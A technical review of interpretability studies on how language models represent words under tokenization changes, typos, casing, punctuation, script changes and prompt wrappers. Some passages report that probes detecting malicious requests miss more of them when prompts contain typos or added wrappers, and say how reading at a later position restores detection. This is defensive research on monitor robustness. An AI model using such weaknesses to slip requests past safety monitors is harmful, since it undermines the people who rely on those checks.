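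The rule has an advantage over a trained probe because it is not fitted to the retokenized text. It uses vectors the model learned for whole tokens, so a high score means activations computed from single letters point towards those vectors. Pooling is more of a concern, since a long question produces hundreds of candidates and a token might appear at an unrelated position. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a token only if it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but their pattern across layers stayed the same. Dividing the text at random also gave a similar pattern.

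The table shows their results on ARC-Easy, with each model's recovery score taken from its best layer.

| Model | Accuracy, canonical | Change with single characters | Best recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen has the lowest word-recovery score but loses the least accuracy, while Llama has a higher score and loses far more accuracy. This is hard to explain if recovering words is what makes a model robust.

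The layer at which words become recoverable explains part of the puzzle. Llama's best score comes from a late layer, and only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable in its early layers. Words that appear late may not help with the answer. Within a model family, early recovery goes together with robustness. Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points respectively, and the larger models recovered more in their early layers. But this relationship doesn't hold across all families. Mistral-7B had a recovery pattern broadly similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, but it lost 58.4 points.

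Alternatively, the rule may read some models better than others. Qwen's score depended strongly on token length. It peaked at 86% for tokens of two characters and was only 39% for those of five or more, where Gemma reached 82%. Many of the most important words in science questions are long, yet Qwen answered nearly all the questions correctly. It may represent these words in directions that don't match its input vectors, or it may answer without forming a vector for each whole token. A probe trained on Qwen's own activations could help distinguish these explanations.

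Some models, including Gemma-2, use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them. In the late layers of these models, the rule can also detect a token the model is about to predict, and that token counts as recovered if it appears elsewhere in the question. The check restricted to a token's own characters makes this less likely.

A high score therefore shows that a simple, fixed rule can recover many canonical tokens, but a low score doesn't show that they are missing, and a difference between two models may come from the rule. The score also counts every distinct token equally, so "the" counts as much as the one word on which the answer depends. Despite its name, the score measures the recovery of tokens. For a word like "Colosseum", the targets are its four canonical tokens, so the model could rebuild the whole word and still score zero on it.

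### Removing the word and separating its letters

To test whether the model uses the recovered tokens, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each canonical token $t$, they took the vector $w_t$ that the model uses to predict it, and changed the activations at the token's characters to

$$h_j^{(\ell)} - \langle h_j^{(\ell)}, w_t\rangle\, w_t .$$

They did this at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers, and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, removing the quarter of recovered tokens that appeared early caused most of the drop, and removing the later ones made little difference. This supports the explanation based on timing, since Llama's high score comes mostly from tokens that its answers don't depend on.

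Two details make the result harder to interpret. First, the formula removes the part along $w_t$ correctly only if that vector has length 1. If its length were 2, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount and leave a large component in the opposite direction. Second, the recovery score uses input vectors, while the removal uses output vectors. These differ in Qwen2.5-7B, so the removal may have missed what the score measured, or damaged something else. Removing the vector of an unrelated word at the same positions would show how much of the loss is specific to the original word. *From Tokens to Words* made a similar comparison by removing random MLP outputs.

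To test how the letters combine, Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters of the same canonical token, while leaving attention to the rest of the question intact. Accuracy fell sharply when the blocking ran from the early layers onwards, and much less when it started later. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. The models therefore have to combine information about a word's letters early, as the attention patterns in the older study had suggested.

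Yang and colleagues asked a model for the capital of France, with the question split into single characters, and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with a city, usually a capital, so it had mostly lost the information about which country was meant but still used the rest of the question.

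Blocking attention shows that the model needs to pass information between the letters, but it would disrupt any representation built from several letters, even one that didn't resemble the canonical token. Removing $w_t$ tests more directly whether the representation resembles that token. Neither intervention establishes that the rebuilt token has the same effect on the model's answers as the original. To test that, researchers would have to remove the same vector from prompts in canonical tokens and see whether the answers change in the same way.

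### Renaming and respacing code

Programmers often change tokens unintentionally by adding a space or renaming a variable. These edits also change the text, so they isolate the effect of tokenization less well than retokenization does, but they are much more common. Li and colleagues applied their 24 rules for rewriting Java and Python to tasks where a model had to fix a bug, summarise code or translate it into the other language. In one case, adding a space before `factorial` changed the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial". The model had used two different names for the same function in its translation, but it translated the code correctly after the edit.

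Average accuracy can hide such effects. If an edit turns five correct answers out of 100 into wrong ones and four wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy falls by only one point, although nine results have changed. Li and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity, the share of affected problems on which the result changed in either direction. Across nine models, sensitivity averaged 9.3% for renaming and 8.3% for respacing, while no single rule lowered average accuracy by more than 2.9 points. The largest models were usually less sensitive than smaller ones from the same family, but the best of them still had a sensitivity of 5.7% to respacing.

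Token boundaries inside names seem to matter. Llama-3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into "sorted", "L" and "st", but `sorted_lst` into "sorted" and "_lst", so renaming changes the fragments as well as the style. Renaming altered the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 10.6% of problems when the fragments of at least one name changed, compared with 6.6% when they all stayed the same. The other two large models showed similar gaps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fragments, because longer programs contain more names, so they are more likely to fall into the first group, and they may also be harder. Results also changed when the fragments didn't, so some of the sensitivity must have other causes, such as unfamiliar spacing or style.

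Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations for the original and rewritten code were usually most similar in the middle layers, and concluded that the problem originates in the early layers. The low similarity at the input doesn't establish this, because it mostly reflects the different tokens. The rise in the middle layers is more informative and fits the evidence that models reassemble words from their tokens in the early layers. The drop in the final layers may be appropriate, since a model that continues a program should follow the naming and spacing already in use.

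The exceptions were a space inside empty brackets and a space between a closing bracket and a full stop, where similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. This may be partly because Li and colleagues compared the last token of each changed stretch. With empty brackets, that can mean comparing a single token for both brackets with a token for the closing bracket alone. When a variable is renamed, however, both versions end with a piece of the name, and the activation there can represent the whole name.

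They also subtracted each middle-layer activation for the original code from the one for the rewritten code, and plotted the differences with a method that places similar vectors close together. The differences formed separate groups for different rules, so the middle layers still contain information about how the code was rewritten. If each rule added nearly the same vector every time, researchers could subtract that vector before applying a readout, but the plot can't show whether the vectors within a group are similar enough for this to work.

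## Testing with casing, punctuation and typing errors

A typing error or a stray capital changes the text itself, though often by only one character. The network receives a different token at the edited position, and attention can carry the difference to every later position. A test therefore has to measure how large the effect is and how far it spreads.

### At the error and after it

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions, and introduced neighbouring-key typing errors at up to four places in each. They ran the clean and misspelled versions through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and compared activations at four layers of each model. Because every error left the word's token count unchanged, each position in a misspelled prompt had a counterpart in the clean one.

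Misspelling a word rotated the activation at that word by 43° to 56° on average, with no consistent trend from early to late layers. The rotation shrank quickly over the following tokens. In Llama, it fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four layers. The same happened in the other two models at their deepest layer, although two of Qwen's middle layers had temporary increases during the decline.

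The effect of a typing error is likely to decay somewhat at later positions, because it can reach them only through attention, which mixes it with values from all the other words. One odd token is a smaller part of that mixture in a 200-word prompt than in a short one, where it is also often closer to the end. This probably explains why misspelling "France" as "Crance" in a six-word question had such a large effect at the end of the user's turn.

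The angles of 43° to 56° come from positions where the tokens differ, while the 34.6° between unrelated prompts comes from the marker that closes the user's turn, where both prompts have the same token. Comparing these figures therefore doesn't show that a typo disturbs the model more than a change of subject. (The paper's discussion section places the larger angles at the closing marker too, which contradicts the paper's own measurements.) A fair baseline for the misspelled word would be the angle when a different, correctly spelled word replaces it.

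At the closing marker the 34.6° is the right yardstick. The table shows what David and colleagues found there in Llama's last layer.

| Edit | Tokens before the marker | Turn at the marker | Share of 34.6° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% |
| Neighbouring-key error | 10 | 4.7° | 14% |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 23% |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% |

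The last two edits, a full stop and a slash, are equally close to the marker, but the slash has more than three times the effect at the reading position. At the edited token, the full stop turned the activation by 24.7° and the slash by 59.9°. People often end a question with a full stop, whereas a slash rarely ends a sentence and might suggest that something like a file path is about to continue. The two disturbances faded at nearly the same rate relative to their starting size. The turn at the reading position therefore depends on both how unusual the edit is and how far away it is.

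The turn could decay quickly even if the model hasn't repaired the word. If "Colosseum" were changed to "Pantheon" instead of "Colosseim", the later tokens would still be the same and the change would still have to reach them through attention, so the turn might shrink just as fast. Separating repair from dilution would require running this substitution as a negative control or reading out the landmark at the later positions.

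Part of the change that typos cause in a model's internal representations may also be information the model needs, because it has to know that the text contains an error. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies "typo neurons", individual MLP units that respond to misspelled input, and finds that they respond more strongly as the number of errors grows. With 16 errors instead of one, most of the models had many more units that responded this strongly, but Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B did not. The paper suggests that in larger models these neurons can fix typos however many there are. The counts alone are equally consistent with neurons that only detect misspellings.

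*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a useful comparison group. Typing errors in Korean lower the accuracy of models, so a misspelled question might simply put a model in the state it is in whenever it gets a question wrong. To check, the study compares misspelled questions with clean ones that the model already answers incorrectly. It looks for the layer where typos are most visible with the score

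$$J(\ell) = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{typo}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{clean}}) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{typo}})},$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean last-token activation of a group at layer $\ell$ and each $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the group's total variance. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 10, $J$ is 4/20, or 0.2. A high $J$ means that misspelled text is easy to recognise at that layer, not that readouts for other concepts fail there.

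### When a readout looks in the wrong place

David and colleagues also tested how these movements affect a detector. They trained a linear probe to separate malicious requests from benign ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets and Llama's last-layer activation at the closing marker. With false alarms held to 1% of benign prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in clean text and 85.4% in text with a few ordinary typos.

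The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but a few reordered cases have a large effect at such a strict threshold. The 85.4% already accounts for resetting the threshold, so the typing errors did more than shift all the scores together.

Further experiments suggest that the 12-point loss came from the position where the probe read the activation, and that typing errors left the model's representation of what the user wants largely intact. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same position didn't help, as the loss was still 12.5 points. David and colleagues then added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at its end, and discarded the text before the model replied. A new probe at this position caught 99.3% of malicious prompts when clean and 98.7% when misspelled, a loss of only 0.6 points.

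Reading later probably works because an error sits in one token and has little influence a few dozen tokens on, while a request's purpose usually shows in several words, and attention can still gather it from the undamaged ones. Distance is only part of the explanation. At the same distance, the remaining turn was about half as large when the researchers put the added text in a separate system message as when they put it inside the user's message.

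Training the original probe on misspelled examples recovered less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points. A researcher who refit the probe only at the closing marker would therefore have underestimated how much the model retained.

Averaging scores over many token positions is another remedy, but it helps less when errors affect many of those positions. If an error shifts the score at one of 16 tokens by 1.6, the average moves by only 0.1. If errors shift eight of the 16 scores by 1.6 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.8, enough to change many verdicts.

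When the errors were near the end of the message, a probe on the average of the last 16 activations lost 0.9 points, and readouts that used the whole message lost at most 0.5. When there were errors throughout the message, far more than most people make, the 16-token average lost 4.5 points. A readout that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8, more than the 6.9 points lost by the probe on a single position. Readouts that learned which tokens to weight, or took the maximum, lost just under 4, presumably because they could rely on tokens the errors hadn't affected.

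Position may not explain all of the fragility. When David and colleagues tested the single-position probe on a dataset left out of training, with no typing errors added, its AUROC averaged 0.81 across the datasets that contained both kinds of request. They conclude that their probes had learned a mixture of the user's intent and the surface features of particular datasets. A direction that partly tracks surface form will respond to surface edits at any position, so a researcher should test the probe at several distances after the edit and on texts from new sources.

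### Punctuation marks as storage

Edits to punctuation could also matter because some models use punctuation marks to collect information about the preceding text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this on short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown. Then, one layer at a time, they set to zero either the activations at all full stops and question marks or the activations at all other tokens.

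In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation marks were necessary and sufficient, meaning the model failed without them and did well with them alone. The same was true in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

GPT-2's result is less surprising than it sounds because the question mark in the example is the last token, which is probably where the model produces its answer. By the late layers, the activation there has to contain the answer, whatever symbol the token stands for. Adding a word after the question mark in each prompt would separate the effect of the question mark from the effect of being the last token.

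A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses a full stop in the middle of the prompt. Chauhan and colleagues copied the activation at the full stop after "Ben is purple" into the full stop after "Dave is nice", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. At layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that matched the copied sentence about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was almost none in Gemma.

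So in some models a full stop seems to hold a summary of its sentence, at least for a few layers. Deleting it would then remove a place where the model stores information and also move the measurement to another token. For this reason, a truth probe that reads the closing full stop might work well in one model and poorly in another. The experiments cover three small or mid-sized models fine-tuned on one narrow task, and they test what the marks carry, not whether a concept survives when the marks change. The most direct evidence here on whether a concept survives comes from the two substitutions at the end of a prompt, and they concern only distance.

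### Is there a direction for capital letters?

The evidence on casing is thin, and the best-known result concerns a model's output rather than its input. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) studied the vectors that Llama-2-7B uses to predict each token. They took 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always", subtracted the lower-case vector from the capitalised one, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then left each pair out in turn and checked whether its difference pointed in the same direction as the average of the others. The pairs aligned with this direction much better than random pairs of words did.

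They then added a version of this direction, corrected for the uneven spread of the token vectors, to the model's final activation on prompts like "Long live the". "King" became more likely relative to "king", but "queen" did not. If $h$ is the final activation, the model's preference is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{King})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{King}} - u_{\text{king}}),$$

so adding $\alpha w$ to $h$ changes it by $\alpha\, w \cdot (u_{\text{King}} - u_{\text{king}})$. The prompt doesn't appear in that expression. The experiment confirms that capitalisation has its own direction among the output vectors, separate from the one for gender, but it would give the same change on every prompt and can't show how the model processes capitals in its input.

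The direction also isn't independent of language. It overlapped with the directions for most pairs of languages, but not with the one for French and Spanish. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that this exception arises because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns.

This method cannot test rare casings that split a word into several tokens, because such a word has no output vector of its own. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, criticise the reliance on single-token pairs and instead use differences between activations, which exist for text of any length. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also considers the method too limited for a general definition, since it covers only the final layer's output vectors.

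### Casings that break words apart

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) isolates casing more directly than the other studies. Llama-3's tokenizer keeps "running" as one token but splits "RUNNING" into two and "RuNnInG" into five. The researchers compared activations for normal text and text with altered casing at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B. The average cosine similarity was 0.496 when the target words were in capitals and 0.341 when their letters alternated between upper and lower case.

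These figures are hard to interpret because they come without a baseline for unrelated text, and because averages over tokens are difficult to compare when the two versions have different numbers of tokens. Alternating case seems to move the activations further than capitals, but it also breaks words into more fragments. Yang and colleagues found that models can rebuild words from single characters, so the last fragment might represent the whole word even when the cosine averaged over all the fragments is low.

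The paper's main finding is that unusual casing attracts attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on the target words rose by about 2.1 percentage points when they were in capitals and 2.8 when they were in alternating case. But the measure adds up the attention to all of a target's tokens, so splitting a word into more tokens could raise the total automatically. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this by comparing two conditions with different token counts and similar gains. However, the target was in alternating case in both conditions and only the surrounding text differed, so the target was split into the same tokens both times.

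They also report that the effect persists in a subset where both the sequence length and the token IDs stay the same. That can't be right as described, since identical token IDs would give the model identical input. If they mean that only the length stayed the same, this subset is their best evidence, with gains of 2.35 points for alternating case and 0.54 for capitals.

The effect on answers depends on which words the researchers changed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options, they targeted the correct answer.

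| Model | Normal | Everything in capitals | Only the correct answer in capitals | Only the correct answer alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 28.1% | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8% | 29.7% | 44.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 51.7% | 61.1% | 51.1% |

Putting everything in capitals moved accuracy by no more than 1.5 points in any of the seven ordinary models. It is the only one of these changes that tests whether meaning survives, because the other two alter the casing of the correct option alone and so make it stand out. Capitals emphasise that option, which works as a hint. Alternating case makes it look odd, and the lower scores could mean that the models read it less accurately or that they are less likely to choose an odd-looking option. Putting a wrong option in the same casing would help to separate these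 explanations.

Dillitzer and colleagues also conclude that models which reason at length before answering are almost unaffected by casing, but the stable scores of their two text-only reasoning models are not evidence of robustness. Those models scored about 4% and 0.3% on normal MMLU-Pro questions, well below random guessing, so the evaluation was evidently not capturing their answers.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have revealed little about casing so far. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared the most active SAE features in Gemma-2-9B with and without an instruction to reply in capitals. Features for programming interfaces, technical content and health terms ranked high in both cases. The most active features may be the ones that respond to nearly any prompt, so a weaker feature for capitals could still exist.

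Some behavioural evidence suggests that models can connect even random casings with the normal spelling. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models on hundreds of copies of a text, each with the case of randomly chosen letters flipped. The flips produced very different tokens, but the models could learn to continue the original text in its normal casing, and larger models did this better. However, they might have learned the connection during fine-tuning. To test whether a concept survives a change of casing without such training, researchers would need to fit a readout for landmarks on normal text and apply it to the last token of "COLOSSEUM" and "CoLoSsEuM".

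## Testing sparse autoencoder features with changes of script, wrapper and wording

Changing a text's script alters it more than changing its casing does, because it replaces every letter instead of reshaping some of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are convenient for testing the effects of such changes because researchers can compare the active features before and after without first fitting a readout.

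Two studies compared the same text in different scripts and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Karne found that a Serbian sentence activates many of the same features in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters and found little overlap between the units they associated with each language before and after the conversion.

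### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne tested five Gemma 3 models on 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Jaccard similarity depended strongly on model size, which is not visible in the averages given earlier, such as 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
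| Paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, different alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the alphabet disturbed the features more than paraphrasing did. The two had about the same effect at one billion parameters, and changing the alphabet had the smaller effect from four billion up. The features of unrelated sentences also became less alike as the models grew, so the improvement is larger than the raw figures for identical sentences suggest. If we rescale those figures so that unrelated sentences score 0 and identical feature sets score 1, they rise from 0.14 in the smallest model to 0.56 in the largest.

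A model might have memorised pairs of identical sentences, since Serbian websites often publish the same text in both alphabets. Its training data is much less likely to include a sentence in one alphabet next to its paraphrase in the other, but such pairs had a similarity of about 0.47.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) repeated the comparison on 300 sentences in the largest of these models and found an even higher similarity between the two alphabets, 0.73. Changing the language to Russian while keeping the script lowered the similarity to 0.50. The overlap between alphabets stayed high through most of the layers and dropped sharply near the output, as expected, since the model has to continue the text in one alphabet.

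Karne's figures all come from the last token. If the sentences end in a full stop, both versions end in the same token, and features that respond to full stops will be active in both. Karne doesn't print the sentences or mention final punctuation. Karne does say that the two alphabets share no tokens. Taken literally, that would rule out a shared full stop, but it may apply only to letters.

A shared full stop couldn't explain the main result, because unrelated sentences would share it too, and they score only 0.28. Whether the sentences end in a full stop matters more for the comparison with paraphrases. If they don't, the Latin and Cyrillic versions end in the same word, while a paraphrase may end in a different one. Some of the paraphrase's lower score would then come from the change of last word, which would weaken the conclusion that wording matters more than script.

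### Units that mark a language

Verma and colleagues studied two Llama and two Gemma models with between one and nine billion parameters. They used sentences with the same meaning in 11 languages and used software to transliterate those in non-Latin scripts into Latin script, once with accents and once without. They examined individual neurons in the models' MLPs and the features of SAEs trained on those MLPs.

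They didn't compare all active units. They first selected units that respond mainly to one or a few languages. For each unit, they measured the share of tokens $P_k$ in language $k$ on which it was active, rescaled the shares to sum to one, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k P'_k \log P'_k, \qquad P'_k = \frac{P_k}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

Units with low entropy count as associated with a language. A unit that is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and on no English or French tokens has an entropy of 0. A unit that is active on 2% of tokens in each of the three languages has the maximum entropy, $\log 3$, or 1.10.

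They ran this selection separately on the original and romanized texts and compared the resulting sets. The Jaccard similarity was mostly below 0.3, except for Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. The romanized sets also shared almost no units with the English sets, so the models weren't processing romanized Hindi as a kind of English. Even removing the accents from romanized text changed most of the selected units.

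### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the features were selected. Karne counts every active feature, while Verma and colleagues discard features with high entropy, which would include one that responded to landmarks in every language. Their SAE features also had to be active in at least 98% of the sentences in some language, and hardly any topic comes up that often. Their procedure therefore removes the features most likely to represent a concept independently of script.

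The remaining units are useful for recognising a language, and script is one of the best clues to it. A unit that responds to Devanagari letters identifies Hindi and Marathi almost perfectly. It does not activate when the text is in Latin letters, which is correct behaviour for a Devanagari detector.

Running the selection twice also exaggerates some differences. If a feature is active in 98.5% of the original Hindi sentences and 97.5% of the romanized ones, and less often in other languages, it passes the filter on the original text but fails on the romanized text. A feature's entropy can also change because the other languages are now in a different script. A feature that responds to Latin letters is fairly selective when only English and Spanish use them, but not when all 11 languages do. Spanish is a helpful control because its text hardly changes, so any loss of overlap must come mostly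 from changes in the other languages' text.

The scripts probably also differ in how common they are in the models' training data. According to Karne, Serbian speakers use both alphabets about equally often, so the training data probably included plenty of each. Many people also type Hindi in Latin letters, but they seldom use the spellings that transliteration software produces. The software would typically turn the Hindi word for "no" into "nahīṁ", or "nahim" without accents, whereas people tend to write "nahin" or "nahi".

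Converting Chinese characters to the Latin alphabet loses information. "Mother" (mā) and "horse" (mǎ) both become "ma" without tone marks, and many characters share a spelling even with them. This makes the conversion much riskier than switching Serbian between Cyrillic and Latin, where each version almost completely determines the other.

Verma and colleagues checked whether the models understood romanized text by having them translate it into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare a translation with a reference.

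| Language | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, original | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They conclude that the models understand romanized text but process it separately. That is convincing for Russian, where the scores hardly fall and the active units still differ. For Japanese, the scores suggest that the models understood little, so we should expect the active units to change.

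Where the activations are measured probably also contributes. Karne reads the last token, whose activation can draw on the whole sentence. Verma and colleagues count every token, including the first fragments of words, whose activations can reflect little more than a few letters. They also examine what single MLPs compute, while Karne examines the residual stream.

The studies agree about the effect of model size. Verma and colleagues' average overlap rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. They emphasise how low 0.25 is, but it is more than double the smaller model's figure. Neither study applies its measure to the other's texts. Comparing all features at the last token of original and romanized Russian would show how much of the gap between the studies' results comes from the selection of features.

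Verma and colleagues' data also contain evidence that something survives the change of script. They tested how well each unit's average activity in a language predicted that language's family, grammar and sounds. The units they had selected for both the original and the romanized text predicted these properties best.

### Shuffled words and disabled units

Verma and colleagues then kept the script and shuffled the words within each sentence. The overlap between the units selected before and after shuffling was about 0.60, far higher than after romanization. This makes it less likely that the low overlap after romanization is just noise from selecting the units twice. The result also fits the idea that these units respond to letters and common words, which shuffling leaves intact, and depend little on grammar.

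Overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai. These three don't put spaces between words, so a program that finds words by their spaces would leave the sentences almost unchanged. That can't fully explain the high overlap, because Korean and the Cyrillic languages use spaces and were stable too.

Finally, they tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They split the neurons into two groups: those selected for both scripts and those selected only for the original script. While the model processed Hindi, they replaced one group's activity with its average on English text, and vice versa. The table shows perplexity with the replacement divided by perplexity without it.

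| Model | Hindi, both scripts | Hindi, original script only | English, both scripts | English, original script only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.06 | 7.74 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.23 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 5.21 |

The model often stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English, to which it gives higher probabilities, so the value of 0.31 doesn't show that its Hindi improved. In Llama-3-8B, the same intervention raised perplexity almost eightfold, and some outputs switched to other languages such as Bengali. Perplexity is a poor measure of damage here because a model that switches language can score better or worse depending on the language it switches to.

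In a related experiment, they zeroed the neurons that had survived shuffling. In Llama-3.2-1B, this multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for zeroing random neurons. The model also began to mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single words, which didn't happen when they zeroed random neurons. The random neurons were a less dependable control in Gemma, because zeroing them also had large effects. Perplexity fell to 31% of its original value in English and 15% in Chinese.

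The paper gives two incompatible interpretations of these results. According to the main text, the neurons least sensitive to surface form matter most for generating text, but according to an appendix, the neurons tied to script matter most. The Llama results fit the appendix better, since neurons selected for both scripts had little effect and neurons selected only for the original script had a large effect. The neurons that survive shuffling also fit the appendix's interpretation if they mostly track letters. But none of these interventions tests whether neurons represent what a sentence is about, which is different from keeping the output in the right script.

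### Which features move when a prompt gets a wrapper

Changing a sentence's script changes every letter. Adding a wrapper such as "Prompt:" leaves the original sentence intact, so it is less obvious which features should react. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) look for features that react repeatedly and in the same direction, and summarise them with a "redistribution sensitivity score".

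The procedure starts with one prompt and several variants of one kind, for example five different format wrappers. For each feature $f$ and variant $v$, it takes the change in activity $\delta_{v,f} = a_f(x_v) - a_f(x_0)$ and averages its absolute size:

$$h_f = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} |\delta_{v,f}|.$$

The 400 features with the largest averages become candidates. A candidate passes only if it changed in at least four of the five variants and at least 80% of those changes were in the same direction. The score for the prompt is the average $h_f$ of the 20 passing candidates with the largest $h_f$. These invented numbers show the effect of the rules.

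| Feature | Changes in five variants | $h_f$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +2, +4, +3, −1 | 2.6 | Kept |
| B | +5, −4, +5, −5, +4 | 4.6 | Dropped, no consistent direction |
| C | 0, 0, +9, 0, 0 | 1.8 | Dropped, only one change |
| D | −1, −1, −2, −1, 0 | 1.0 | Kept |

The score is the average of 2.6 and 1.0, which is 1.8. Feature B changes most, but we can't tell whether it will rise or fall just from knowing that a wrapper is present.

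Mei and Ma applied this to 1,000 English prompts, six kinds of rewrite and 27 SAEs from eight models. They always read the last token of a phrase that appeared unchanged in every version. To compare SAEs with different scales, they divided each SAE's scores by its average over the six kinds of rewrite, so 1 is that SAE's average. The table's examples are changes to a sentence about a woman called Maya who buys concert tickets.

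| Rewrite | Example | Score | Jaccard similarity of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 1.47 | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles to ignore comes first | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| Wrapper about the task | A request to restate and answer comes first | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper | The label "Prompt:" comes first | 1.16 | 0.38 |
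| Punctuation | An extra comma | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Added context and wrappers moved the features more than local edits did in all 27 SAEs. On variants not used to select them, the chosen features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random candidates. But which features moved depended on the kind of rewrite. The sets chosen for two different kinds had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.35, so there is no single list of format features that a researcher could ignore.

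Substituting the names works as a negative control, though it wasn't meant as one. It changes who bought the tickets, but it had the smallest effect of all the changes. A sentence about someone else therefore shares more features with the original than the same sentence with a label in front does. The total number of shared features mostly reflects things other than the concept being tested, so a researcher who wants to know whether that concept survives has to track its own features.

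The ranking also depends on how large each edit is. Adding a sentence changes a prompt more than adding a comma, and the scores generally rose when Mei and Ma made a given kind of edit larger. They don't claim that their levels of strength are equivalent across kinds of edit, so we can't tell from the table whether a three-token wrapper matters more than three misplaced commas.

Adding context or a wrapper moves the phrase to a later position, which could itself change the features. Mei and Ma ran experiments with Pythia, a small model that reacts especially strongly to added sentences. When they stopped the model from attending to the added text, the reaction fell to between 5% and 10% of its original size. This suggests that, in Pythia, most of the reaction came from the words in the added sentence and little from the change in position.

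### From moved features to changed decisions

To test whether these movements matter, Mei and Ma trained linear readouts on SAE features to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted one readout for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, using only unmodified prompts, and then kept the weights and threshold fixed. On unmodified prompts, the AUROC was 0.941 for Gemma and 0.919 for Llama, and it stayed above 0.90 for every kind of rewrite. Even so, rewriting the prompts changed 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions, depending on the model and the kind of rewrite.

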